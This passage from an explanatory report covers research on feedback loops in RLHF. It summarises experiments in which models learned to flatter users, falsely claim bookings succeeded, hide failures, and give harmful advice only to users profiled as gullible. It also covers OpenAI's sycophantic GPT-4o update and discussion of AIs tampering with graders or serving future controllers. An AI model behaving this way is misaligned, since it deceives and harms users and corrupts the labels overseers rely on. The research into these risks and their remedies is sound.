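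Carroll had already helped to lead a study of user feedback, in which Williams and colleagues used language models instead of real users. The models rated the conversations and, in two of the four settings, also wrote the users' follow-up messages. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
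| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as using heroin again | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | A ticket or a restaurant table, when the booking system was down | Claim that the booking had gone through, or put the user off the idea |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to do something risky, such as skipping vital medication | Leave out the dangers, so that the user went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

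The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model and picked out those with the best and worst ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization to make answers like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and answers like those in the worst-rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new model. The model could discover a new trick only by producing it at random, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

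Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users rewarded harmful answers. The model received notes from earlier conversations, which might describe the user as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else properly. In one pair of test conversations, a chef called Mateo gave the same word-for-word account of losing his temper at work and at home. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

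A model can learn to exploit even a 2% minority of users because, if it can tell them apart from the other 98%, doing so doesn't lower its ratings from the rest. In follow-up tests where half of the users were susceptible, the model could also identify them by arbitrary traits or subtle differences in the first message, though this was sometimes harder. This targeting is a particular risk of training on users' ratings. When paid judges rate the answers, a model usually has no information about the person who will read its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on judges in general.

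The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even at 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When the system failed during an attempt to buy a film festival pass, the model did not mention the failure, but suggested that subtitles could be tiring and that the user might watch a trailer before committing.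 In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. On one sycophancy test from Sharma and colleagues, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in which 2% of users were susceptible. The test questions did not contain the notes that triggered the behaviour. Williams and colleagues concluded that developers need to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

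They also tried rewarding the model for results up to ten steps ahead, since a model that plans further ahead might manipulate people more. This did not produce more harm than rewarding it for one or two steps, because training became too unstable. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a better training method.

The study is strong evidence that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a weakness in its feedback. It doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

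### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people used it every week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

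According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

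OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It had therefore relied on approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. A trial based on users' approval is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way.

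This is the best-documented case in a widely used product. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unknown how much the clicks contributed to the problem. OpenAI also did not report whether users came to believe anything false.

There may be a general reason why users' ratings favour agreement more than paid judges' ratings do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias is strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer. Someone who holds a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that shares it, whereas an independent judge may know better. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture but does not test it.

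### Where agreement comes from in current models

Recent measurements make it doubtful that training on approval is the main cause of sycophancy, although the studies above might suggest it is. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of three open models from different stages of training. The table shows how often the models behaved sycophantically after learning to imitate example answers, after training on preferences, and in their final released versions.

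| Behaviour | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53% → 48% → 43% | 61% → 64% → 68% | 51% → 45% → 46% |
| Sides with the opinion that the user has expressed | 92% → 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% → 94% | 85% → 92% → 94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 77% → 74% → 75% | 84% → 88% → 87% | 75% → 74% → 74% |

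Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most in its last training stage, from 82% to 94%. That stage rewarded the model for results that software can check automatically, such as correct answers to problems.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples probably matters more than people's preferences. That is a reasonable conclusion from the results for these small models, but the two causes are hard to separate. OpenAI notes, in describing its own training, that the example answers may come from people or from existing models. If those models had already learned from human approval to be agreeable, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them. Researchers comparing training stages would then attribute the habit to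 the examples.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved copies. They gave each copy a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark, and then asked the model for a second verdict. Comparing the second verdicts in the two cases measures how much the user's disagreement sways the model, but does not distinguish abandoning a right verdict from correcting a wrong one.

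In most of the models, this tendency appeared before the later stages of training. In OLMo 3, disagreement initially raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points. The increase reached 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers added text written as instructions and answers. Later training typically changed the average by about 11 points, up in some models and down in others.

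The later stages had a much greater effect on which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the final version of Tülu 3, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding data from the copy saved after its preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding data from a different model built on the same base removed only 19%. Two models with similar average scores can therefore give way on quite different questions, so testing one is a poor way to find the other's weak points.

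*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they chose from, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and the less often it did so on the rest. Training that has both effects may barely change the average rate of agreement, which may help to explain why preference training has such mixed effects on averages.

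### Which studies show a false answer causing its acceptance

A sycophantic model usually repeats a mistake the user has already made. This can entrench the mistake, but it is different from convincing someone of a new falsehood. The tests by Yang and colleagues and by Huang and Cai measure how much a user's views influence the model, and no person judges whether to believe the reply. OpenAI likewise described flattery and validation. The crowd workers who read about misconceptions sometimes chose a false answer, but Sharma and colleagues did not report what the workers believed beforehand, so some may already have held the misconception.

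The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of a model's argument. They measured how often judges accepted wrong answers on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. Each question had only two options, so both models chose the same wrong one and only their arguments differed. With the general reward, judges accepted that option 46.7% of the time after reading the original model's argument and 70.2% of the time after reading the trained model's, so the change in argument raised acceptance by 23.5 points.

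The faults that Chandna and colleagues found concern how the model came to write such arguments. They do not undermine this comparison, because the human judges could consult the passage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a well-argued falsehood can persuade judges who would otherwise have rejected it, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce one. The programming result is harder to interpret because two incorrect programs can contain different errors.

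The false booking confirmations also fit the description. The simulated user gave a good rating because the model claimed that the table was booked, and would probably have given a bad one if the model had told the truth. But that user was a program following its designers' instructions.

In neither experiment could changes in the judges' beliefs affect later labels. Wen and colleagues trained against fixed rewards and then measured the judges' reactions, while Williams and colleagues retrained repeatedly on simulated users who did not change.

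## Measuring how much answers change human labels

In the town hall example, β was given as 0.6. A real developer would have to estimate how much people's labels change when the model's prediction changes, either by running experiments on labellers or by examining how the model changes between rounds of retraining.

### Showing labellers different answers

The most direct method is a randomised test. Suppose a developer shows 1,000 randomly chosen people an estimated probability of 0.4 that the town hall burned down, and another 1,000 an estimate of 0.6. If 44% of the first group and 56% of the second accept the claim, raising the estimate by 0.2 has raised the average label by 0.12, so β is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. Because people were assigned at random, only the estimate and sampling error can explain the difference. With groups of this size, sampling error would typically shift the measured β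 by about 0.11.

Showing estimates of 0 and 1 instead would cut that error to about 0.02, but testing only these extremes may not show how people respond to estimates in between. For the users who ask three times and believe the majority, this test would give a β of 1, although they respond more strongly than that near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The developer needs to test several values, including some close to the model's current predictions.

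A simpler test compares people who see the model's answer with people who don't. This measures how far the current answer has shifted the labels, which is different from β. At the town hall's fixed point, 50% of people who see the answer accept the claim. The test would find a shift of 30 points if 20% would have accepted it unaided, and no shift if 50% would have. β is 0.6 in both cases, so a model that predicted 0.7 would raise acceptance to 62% either way. A thorough test therefore needs one group that sees no answer and several groups that each see a different one.

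Both tests understate the influence if people in the group shown no answer have already read the model's answer or heard it from a friend.

### Comparing three successive models

Hardt shows that a developer can also recover β without an experiment, from three models in a row. In the linear loop, each change in the prediction is β times the previous change. The first three predictions for the town hall were 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392. The changes are 0.12 and 0.072, and

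β = 0.072 / 0.12 = 0.6

With β at 0.6, the stable signal is 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the fixed point is 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. After two rounds of retraining, the developer can therefore calculate where the loop will settle. If training includes a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, the ratio of successive changes in the predictions must be multiplied by 1 + δ to give β. With δ at 1, the predictions would be 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, which give a ratio of 0.3 and again a β of 0.6.

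When β differs between claims, the developer should calculate it separately for each one. The predictions for the false tunnel claim were 0.05, 0.095 and 0.1355, which give a β of 0.9. Hardt's formula for a single shared β would combine the two claims into an estimate of 0.64, because it gives more weight to predictions that move a lot. From that estimate alone, the developer could not tell which claim has the most dangerous feedback.

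The method fails if the model's predictions have stopped changing, since the ratio is then zero divided by zero. It also fails if the stable signal or β changes between rounds. For example, if a newspaper story about the fire raises the stable signal from 0.2 to 0.25 before the third model is trained, the third prediction is 0.442 instead of 0.392, and the ratio is 1.02. The developer would conclude that the loop was unstable, even though β was still 0.6.

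Slow training can also make a model's answers seem to influence the labels when they don't. Suppose people ignore the model and half of them always accept the claim, but a penalty keeps each new model's prediction halfway between the average label and the previous model's prediction. If the first model predicts 0, the next two predict 0.25 and 0.375. The second change is half the first, so the ratio is 0.5, although the true β is 0. Penalties of this kind are common in RLHF, so a developer would have to correct for them.

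Hardt's calculation also assumes unlimited labels. With 100 labels a round, sampling error would typically shift the town hall estimate by more than 0.5, making it useless. With 10,000 labels, the error falls to about 0.06, but it grows again in later rounds as the changes between models shrink. A randomised test is therefore better when a developer can run one. The three-model method is most useful for old records, since nobody can go back and show people a different answer.

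### How far conversation moves opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved them by 8.3 points, and members of the public moved them by 4.7.

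The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

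These effects followed long conversations, typically about 14 minutes, in which the AI was trying to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

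The single conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect, although a finer three-question scale showed a small shift.

One reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added site features that encouraged talk about economics. The rest usually saw only a brief aside. But rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that even for people who received at least one such argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.

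If a neutral chatbot counts as a prediction of 0.5 and one that argues for basic income counts as a prediction of 1, the open conversation corresponds to a β of about 0.4 and the covert argument to about 0.02. Both figures are crude, and they are probably too high because the chatbot always argued against the user's existing view. A deployed model that gave all users the same answer would often agree with them.

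The gap between the two figures matters for retraining because judges have to read the answer they are rating, but they have seen answers from earlier versions only if they happened to ask about the same subject. The influence of the answer being rated is therefore more like that of the open conversation, while the effect of earlier answers has had time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An old answer may therefore affect a label much less than the answer being rated, except on subjects that people ask about very often.

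### People who check factual answers

Shifts in policy opinions are an imperfect guide to shifts in judgments of fact. People have often held their policy opinions for years and share them with friends, which should make them harder to change than a guess about an unfamiliar fact. But people can look up many facts and change their minds back. Policy questions also have no answer key, so a shift in opinion doesn't show whether people have become better or worse at telling true from false.

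Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one right and one wrong option. In their first experiment, 123 students answered all of them and then discussed five with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular option. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student. Students were randomly assigned to discuss either a question they had got right, with the model arguing for the wrong answer, or one they had got wrong, with the model arguing for the right answer.

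The model won 79% of these last conversations, though the students were so unsure of their first answers that about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. The model won 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' accuracy went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. By the truth-tracking test, most of this influence was manipulation, since the model could win almost regardless of the facts.

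Learning the correct answers made the students more careful. A model that had been right in all four earlier conversations won the fifth 95% of the time, while one that had been wrong in all four won 61% of the time. But across the experiments where participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong model won 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Judges who rate answers they can't check are in a similar position, because they never find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

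These figures are probably near the upper end of how much an answer can change a person's judgment. Jones and colleagues based the last conversation on the question each student was least sure about, and they told the model to be as persuasive as possible. A model also persuaded people less when it only stated its answer than when it discussed the question with them.

An AI's good record can make its later errors more damaging. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI's help. In the last round, one group unknowingly received answers from a deceptive assistant instead. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. People may rely on an AI even when they can check other sources. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking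 tool, but many still relied on the chatbot, whose answer they had seen first.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to a paid labeller's work. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of more careful raters. Some workers had no help, while others saw the output of an AI fact-checker. The important comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60% of the time.

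Without help, workers judged 71% of the sentences correctly where the fact-checker was right and 62% where it was wrong. Seeing its verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy to 86% where it was right but significantly lowered it where it was wrong, because they followed the verdict in both cases. Seeing only the web pages and quotations it had found raised their accuracy to 79% where it was right and left it about the same where it was wrong, which suggests that this material moved labels toward the truth.

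The influence also changed over time. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy across the whole set had risen from 75% to 83%. On the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, its full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made workers less accurate overall. Labellers who gain experience like this would make the three-model method unreliable, because it needs β to stay the same from round to round.

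### Influence already in the labels

Some labellers now see a model's suggestion before they give a label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes the use of language models in labelling as becoming widespread. In the study, crowd workers labelled 200 passages from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination with themes such as mistrust or family influence. Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

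Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When the workers saw GPT-4's choices first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident. They marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 passages without suggestions and in 19 with them.

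A developer who tested GPT-4 against the second set of labels would also overrate it. GPT-4's average score on a standard measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the test used labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show which labels were better. Because Schroeder and colleagues supplied the suggestions, their figures measure how strongly a suggestion influences a label, but not how many labellers consult a model on their own.

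Labels can shift even without any answers from a model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) shifted them deliberately. RLHF relies on a formula for how people choose, and if people choose differently, the system learns the wrong thing from their choices. The researchers kept the formula and tried to get people to choose the way it predicts.

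Participants watched pairs of short trips by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They all learned the same scoring rules, such as losing a point for each move, gaining one for a coin and gaining 50 for reaching the destination. The vehicle might earn more points in one trip but end the other better placed to reach the destination. Someone who counts the points earned prefers the first trip, while someone who looks for good decisions prefers the second.

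The researchers could push people towards either way of choosing by showing the relevant number beside each trip or by teaching them to calculate it. Changing only the wording of the question also sometimes worked. Teaching had a weaker effect when people moved on to a different game, where only the simpler method of counting points carried over.

None of this changed what people were trying to achieve, and in several cases the system learned better goals from the altered choices. But the altered choices show that the stable signal depends partly on how a developer asks for labels. If a company rewrites its instructions to labellers between two rounds of retraining, the average label can change for that reason alone, and the three-model method would wrongly count the change as feedback from the model.

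### Loops that researchers have measured

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studied a loop in which a model's labels enter the training data directly. Some people tag their photographs by hand, others let a model do it, and the developer later trains a new model on all the tagged photographs. Each round adds m labels from people and k from the model to the data.

How fast errors grow depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Suppose two-thirds of the hospital workers in a set of photographs are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely answer tags every new picture "nurse". If its tagged pictures double the size of the dataset, the share tagged as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that says "nurse" two-thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual pictures but keeps the share at 67%.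 Models trained by reinforcement learning may behave more like the first model.

Let g be the largest gap between the bias of a model's output and the bias of the data it was trained on. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if this gap does not grow as the data accumulate, then however many rounds follow,

total added bias ≤ g × (m + k) / m

If people provide one in five new labels, the multiplier is 5, so a gap of 2 percentage points can add at most 10 points of bias. This is the same multiplier as in the linear loop. When a share k / (m + k) of the labels copies the model, β equals that share, and 1 / (1 − β) equals (m + k) / m.

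The experiments covered three tasks. A simple image classifier's bias stayed stable, as the theory predicted. Gender bias grew quickly in the task of describing who was doing what in a picture. Language models became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so when they picked their words partly at random than when they searched for the most probable text.

The human labels in this model come from people the machine has not influenced. If people are partly persuaded, the multiplier should grow. Suppose again that one label in five comes from a person, but that these people's labels move half as much as the machine's prediction. In the linear loop, β is then (4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, and the multiplier is 10 instead of 5.

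None of these experiments followed the full loop with real people and answers whose truth was known. Jones and colleagues and Jain and colleagues met both conditions, but didn't train new models on the verdicts they collected. Taori and Hashimoto retrained their models repeatedly, in a loop with no one to persuade. Wei and colleagues let preferences drift towards the model over many rounds, but simulated the user with a formula. Companies such as Cursor retrain on real customers' choices several times a day, but a click that accepts a suggestion doesn't show what the customer would have done without it.

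Researchers could extend the method of Jones and colleagues to cover the missing steps. They could train a model on the students' final answers, have it advise a new group of students on the same questions, and repeat this twice more. If they also showed some students in each group a different answer at random, they could estimate β both ways and see whether the estimates agreed.

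## Collecting labels from people who have not seen the answer

A developer who finds that a model's answers are changing the labels can collect blind labels, which come from people who have neither seen the model's answer nor been influenced by it. The model still answers every question, and nearly all users still read its answers, but training uses only the blind labels.

### How blind labelling works

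Suppose people keep asking a model how likely it is that the town hall burned down in 1911. Each time, the software stores the model's estimate. A random draw, which the model can't predict, then selects a small fraction of cases for training. In the rest, the user gets the estimate. In the selected cases, the software withholds the estimate, and a person who has seen only the question records whether they believe the claim. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between this label and the stored estimate.

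The people giving the labels haven't read the model's estimate, so it can't affect their answers. In Hardt's formula, where the average label is s + βh, this makes β zero. If 20% of people accept the claim about the fire unaided, the next model predicts 0.2 regardless of what the previous one predicted, and later models stay there instead of climbing to 0.5. If 5% accept the false claim about the tunnel, the estimate for that claim stays at 0.05. If half of people accept the claim about the fire unaided, the developer learns that the loop had not inflated the estimate for that claim.

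Persuasion within a single round also stops increasing the model's reward. In the library example, the story about extended hours raised acceptance of the false closing time from 30% to 85%, but it can't affect the labels of people who haven't read it. Labellers can still make their own mistakes. The judge who hadn't visited the library for a year would write down six o'clock, although the library closes at five.

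### Christiano's coin and Armstrong's erased answers

Christiano was the first to propose the random draw. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system flips a biased coin to decide whether to consult a person. In Christiano's example, the chance of consulting a person is 0.001%, and the person may spend hours on each case.

A system that consults people on 0.001% of its decisions needs only about 100 labels for every ten million decisions. Even if each label took $1,000 worth of expert time, the cost would be one cent per decision. But 100 labels are not much to learn from. InstructGPT's training used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the system would have to make 3.3 billion decisions to collect that many labels.

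Christiano expected capable systems to need few labels because they could learn about people in other ways. For example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system would have to consult people more often, although many similar systems could share the labels.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, arrived at a similar design from a different worry. They imagined a very intelligent AI that can only answer questions, and assumed the worst: that some answer would persuade its readers to release it, and that the AI could find this answer. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward of

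R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the AI's answer, F is the quantity the AI is asked to estimate, and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the software erases the answer before anyone can read it, and 0 otherwise. If the answer is erased, an automatic system waits for the outcome and then scores the answer. Otherwise the AI gets no reward and is switched off before people read the answer. The answer therefore affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the AI can't increase its reward by persuading readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

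This oracle learns from what happens rather than from what people believe, so it needs questions with measurable outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased.

They tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors did see it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6, and for which the network predicted 6, earned 7.8. The network trained only on predictions that nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong because each profit came out 30% higher than predicted. Ordinary retraining would have led the network to predict 10.5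 for the same company, and the company would then have earned 10.5.

For some questions, the answer is the same whether or not anyone reads the estimate. An estimate can't change whether the town hall burned down, for example. A newspaper deciding whether to publish a forecast of a bank run has a harder choice, because publishing it could affect whether the run happens, and the forecast describes only what would happen if the newspaper didn't publish it.

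Christiano asked whether the oracle needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a plain predictor would do. Its record of past events includes a mark wherever an erasure happened, and for each new question it predicts what would follow if the mark came next. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) lets erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model. This avoids withholding real answers, but it leaves no real erasures for testing the AI's predictions about what would follow one.

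In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the September 2019 post that connected the two designs, Wei Dai explained that an "erasure" just means that the software has picked a case for training. The design is then ordinary supervised learning that continues while the system is in use, with randomly chosen cases and labels that the system did not influence. People may look at the question when they produce the label, but nobody may see the system's answer until the label exists. Wei Dai noted that supervised learning usually takes this independence for granted. A model that tags a photograph of a cat as "dog" doesn't change the animal in it, but a model that tells people what to believe can change their beliefs.

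### What the random draw guarantees

Developers often choose training cases in advance, and the cases a model meets later may be different. Under counterfactual oversight, training cases are chosen after the model has answered, and any case might be picked. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argued that if the model can't predict which cases will be picked, those cases can't differ noticeably from the rest. A model that behaves well on the training cases must then behave well on the others. The labels also stay current, because people keep labeling cases while the model is in use.

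Drawing cases at random would have helped the developer whose spot checks covered only the 70 questions that judges could check. About 30% of the cases would then have come from the other questions, where the flattering model gave its false answers.

The guarantee is statistical, so it is weak for rare events. If 3% of a model's answers are badly wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If one answer in a million is badly wrong, ten million decisions contain about ten such answers, but a random sample of 100 has only about a one in 10,000 chance of containing any of them.

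The draw also determines only which cases get labels, not what the labeller sees, and Christiano's version doesn't require the labeller to work without seeing the system's answer. His learner tries to produce what an evaluator would rate highly, and the evaluator has to read an answer to rate it. The person in the counterfactual loop receives "relevant context", which could include the system's own proposal. If a developer randomly picked some of the library answers and asked judges to rate them, 85% of the judges would accept the false one. Because the draw is random, that figure would hold for all the other users too, and the developer would have accurately measured how many people the model had fooled.

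### Influence that gets through anyway

Withholding an AI's answer from a labeller doesn't completely isolate the labeller from it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Wei Dai's post that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the AI, so the AI's output could in principle affect it. Turner argued that relying on a grader that is very hard to tamper with has the same weakness as any plan to keep a hostile AI locked up.

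Wei Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the software only stored the answer in memory and compared it with an independent label by a simple formula. Christiano added that gradient descent would not push a model towards tampering. The update depends on how the error would change if the answer changed but the label did not, so it does not reward an answer for interfering with the grader.

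This reply leaves the problem in another form. Wei Dai then pointed out that training might produce a model that tries to match the label, or one that tries to make the grader report a small error. The two would behave identically until they had a chance to tamper. Even a model of the first kind might try to change the label to fit its answer. A safe model would have to reduce its error while treating the label as something it can't influence, which Wei Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

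Wei Dai wrote in the original post that tampering and self-confirming predictions "can't happen" with isolated grading, but later withdrew the claim and added a link to a more cautious view. Supervised learning is still safer than reinforcement learning, partly because its grading is usually simpler and partly because it doesn't try out actions at random and reinforce whatever scores well. In supervised learning, tampering would therefore have to come from a model that had acquired the goal of a low error, whereas reinforcement learning could also find it by trial and error. The objection matters most for systems that can run programs on their developer's computers, since a chatbot whose withheld answer is stored in a file has far fewer ways to reach the grader.

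Influence can also get through in a more ordinary way, through other models. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on the second one's influence. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that separate developers could cause this problem unintentionally. Suppose two companies each withhold their own model's estimate from their labellers, but the labellers have all read the other company's estimate. With the town hall figures, each new prediction is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the other model's last prediction. If both start at 0, both rise through 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 towards 0.5, just as they would if neither company had withheld its estimate.

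The companies could prevent this by sharing one random draw that decides when to withhold both models' answers to a question. They could also look for labellers who rarely use either model. If only a tenth of the labellers had read the other estimate, both predictions would settle at about 0.21.

Labellers may also remember what the same model told them months ago. Hardt proves that even when the signal changes over time, the first model's influence fades as long as the feedback stays weak enough. But the predictions follow the signal as it changes. A model trained on blind labels predicts what people currently believe unaided, so if earlier versions have shaped those beliefs, the feedback returns after a delay.

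How much this matters depends on how long the influence lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of an AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. Suppose half of the labellers read an estimate for the town hall that long ago, and a seventh of its influence remains. The effective β is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/7, or about 0.04, and the prediction settles at 0.21. But if everyone reads about the subject every week, the effective β may stay close to 0.6. Hiding the answer on the day of labelling would then achieve little, and the developer would need labellers who don't use the model at all. They may be hard to find, and their opinions may differ from users' opinions for other reasons.

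Wei Dai's post also lists four problems that the design leaves unsolved:

- The AI might come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will one day change its training labels, and give answers that suit them.
- It might predict that a hostile government or another AI will take control of its labels, and give answers that help the future controller.
- If it can only approximate how a person would answer, the approximation might behave like a person with inhuman values.
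- Training might not produce a model that cares only about its error on the current question.

The first two require a model that reasons about who will control its training and acts on the conclusion, so they are very different from a chatbot flattering its users. The third could arise with any imperfect imitation of a person. The fourth is whether a learner comes to care about later rounds.

### Answers that people can check but not find

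The main drawback of blind labels is that labellers don't get the help a good answer would give them. Few people could find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone shown 83 and 97 can check them in a minute. A blind labeller would probably leave the question blank or guess, and a model trained on those labels would learn to predict blanks and guesses.

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing workers only the evidence the AI had found raised their overall accuracy from about 67% to 72% on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Collecting labels blind would lose those five points. The loss would be larger for mathematics or programming, where a solution that takes days to find can be checked in minutes.

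Blind labels also suit questions with a yes-or-no or numerical answer much better than writing tasks, because a simple formula can compare the label with the model's answer. If the task is to write a program or a letter, the labeller has to write one unaided, and training then teaches the model to imitate that person's work. Such a model would have trouble becoming much better than its labellers, because they could no longer mark an answer as better than anything they would have written.

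Because the method needs few labels, developers can put more time and effort into each one. A team with a month and a library can answer questions that one contractor could not answer in ten minutes, and can visit the town's archives instead of guessing about the fire. Christiano saw this as an advantage of the counterfactual loop, where the team can take its time because nobody is waiting for the answer. Letting the team ask the model for help with parts of the question would make its work easier, but would also let the model influence the label again.

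A developer can also mix blind labels with labels from judges who have seen the model's answer, because even a share of labels from outside the loop weakens the feedback. The blind labels keep the feedback from growing out of control, and the other labels record what judges can check once they have seen the answer.

### Rating a different action from the one taken

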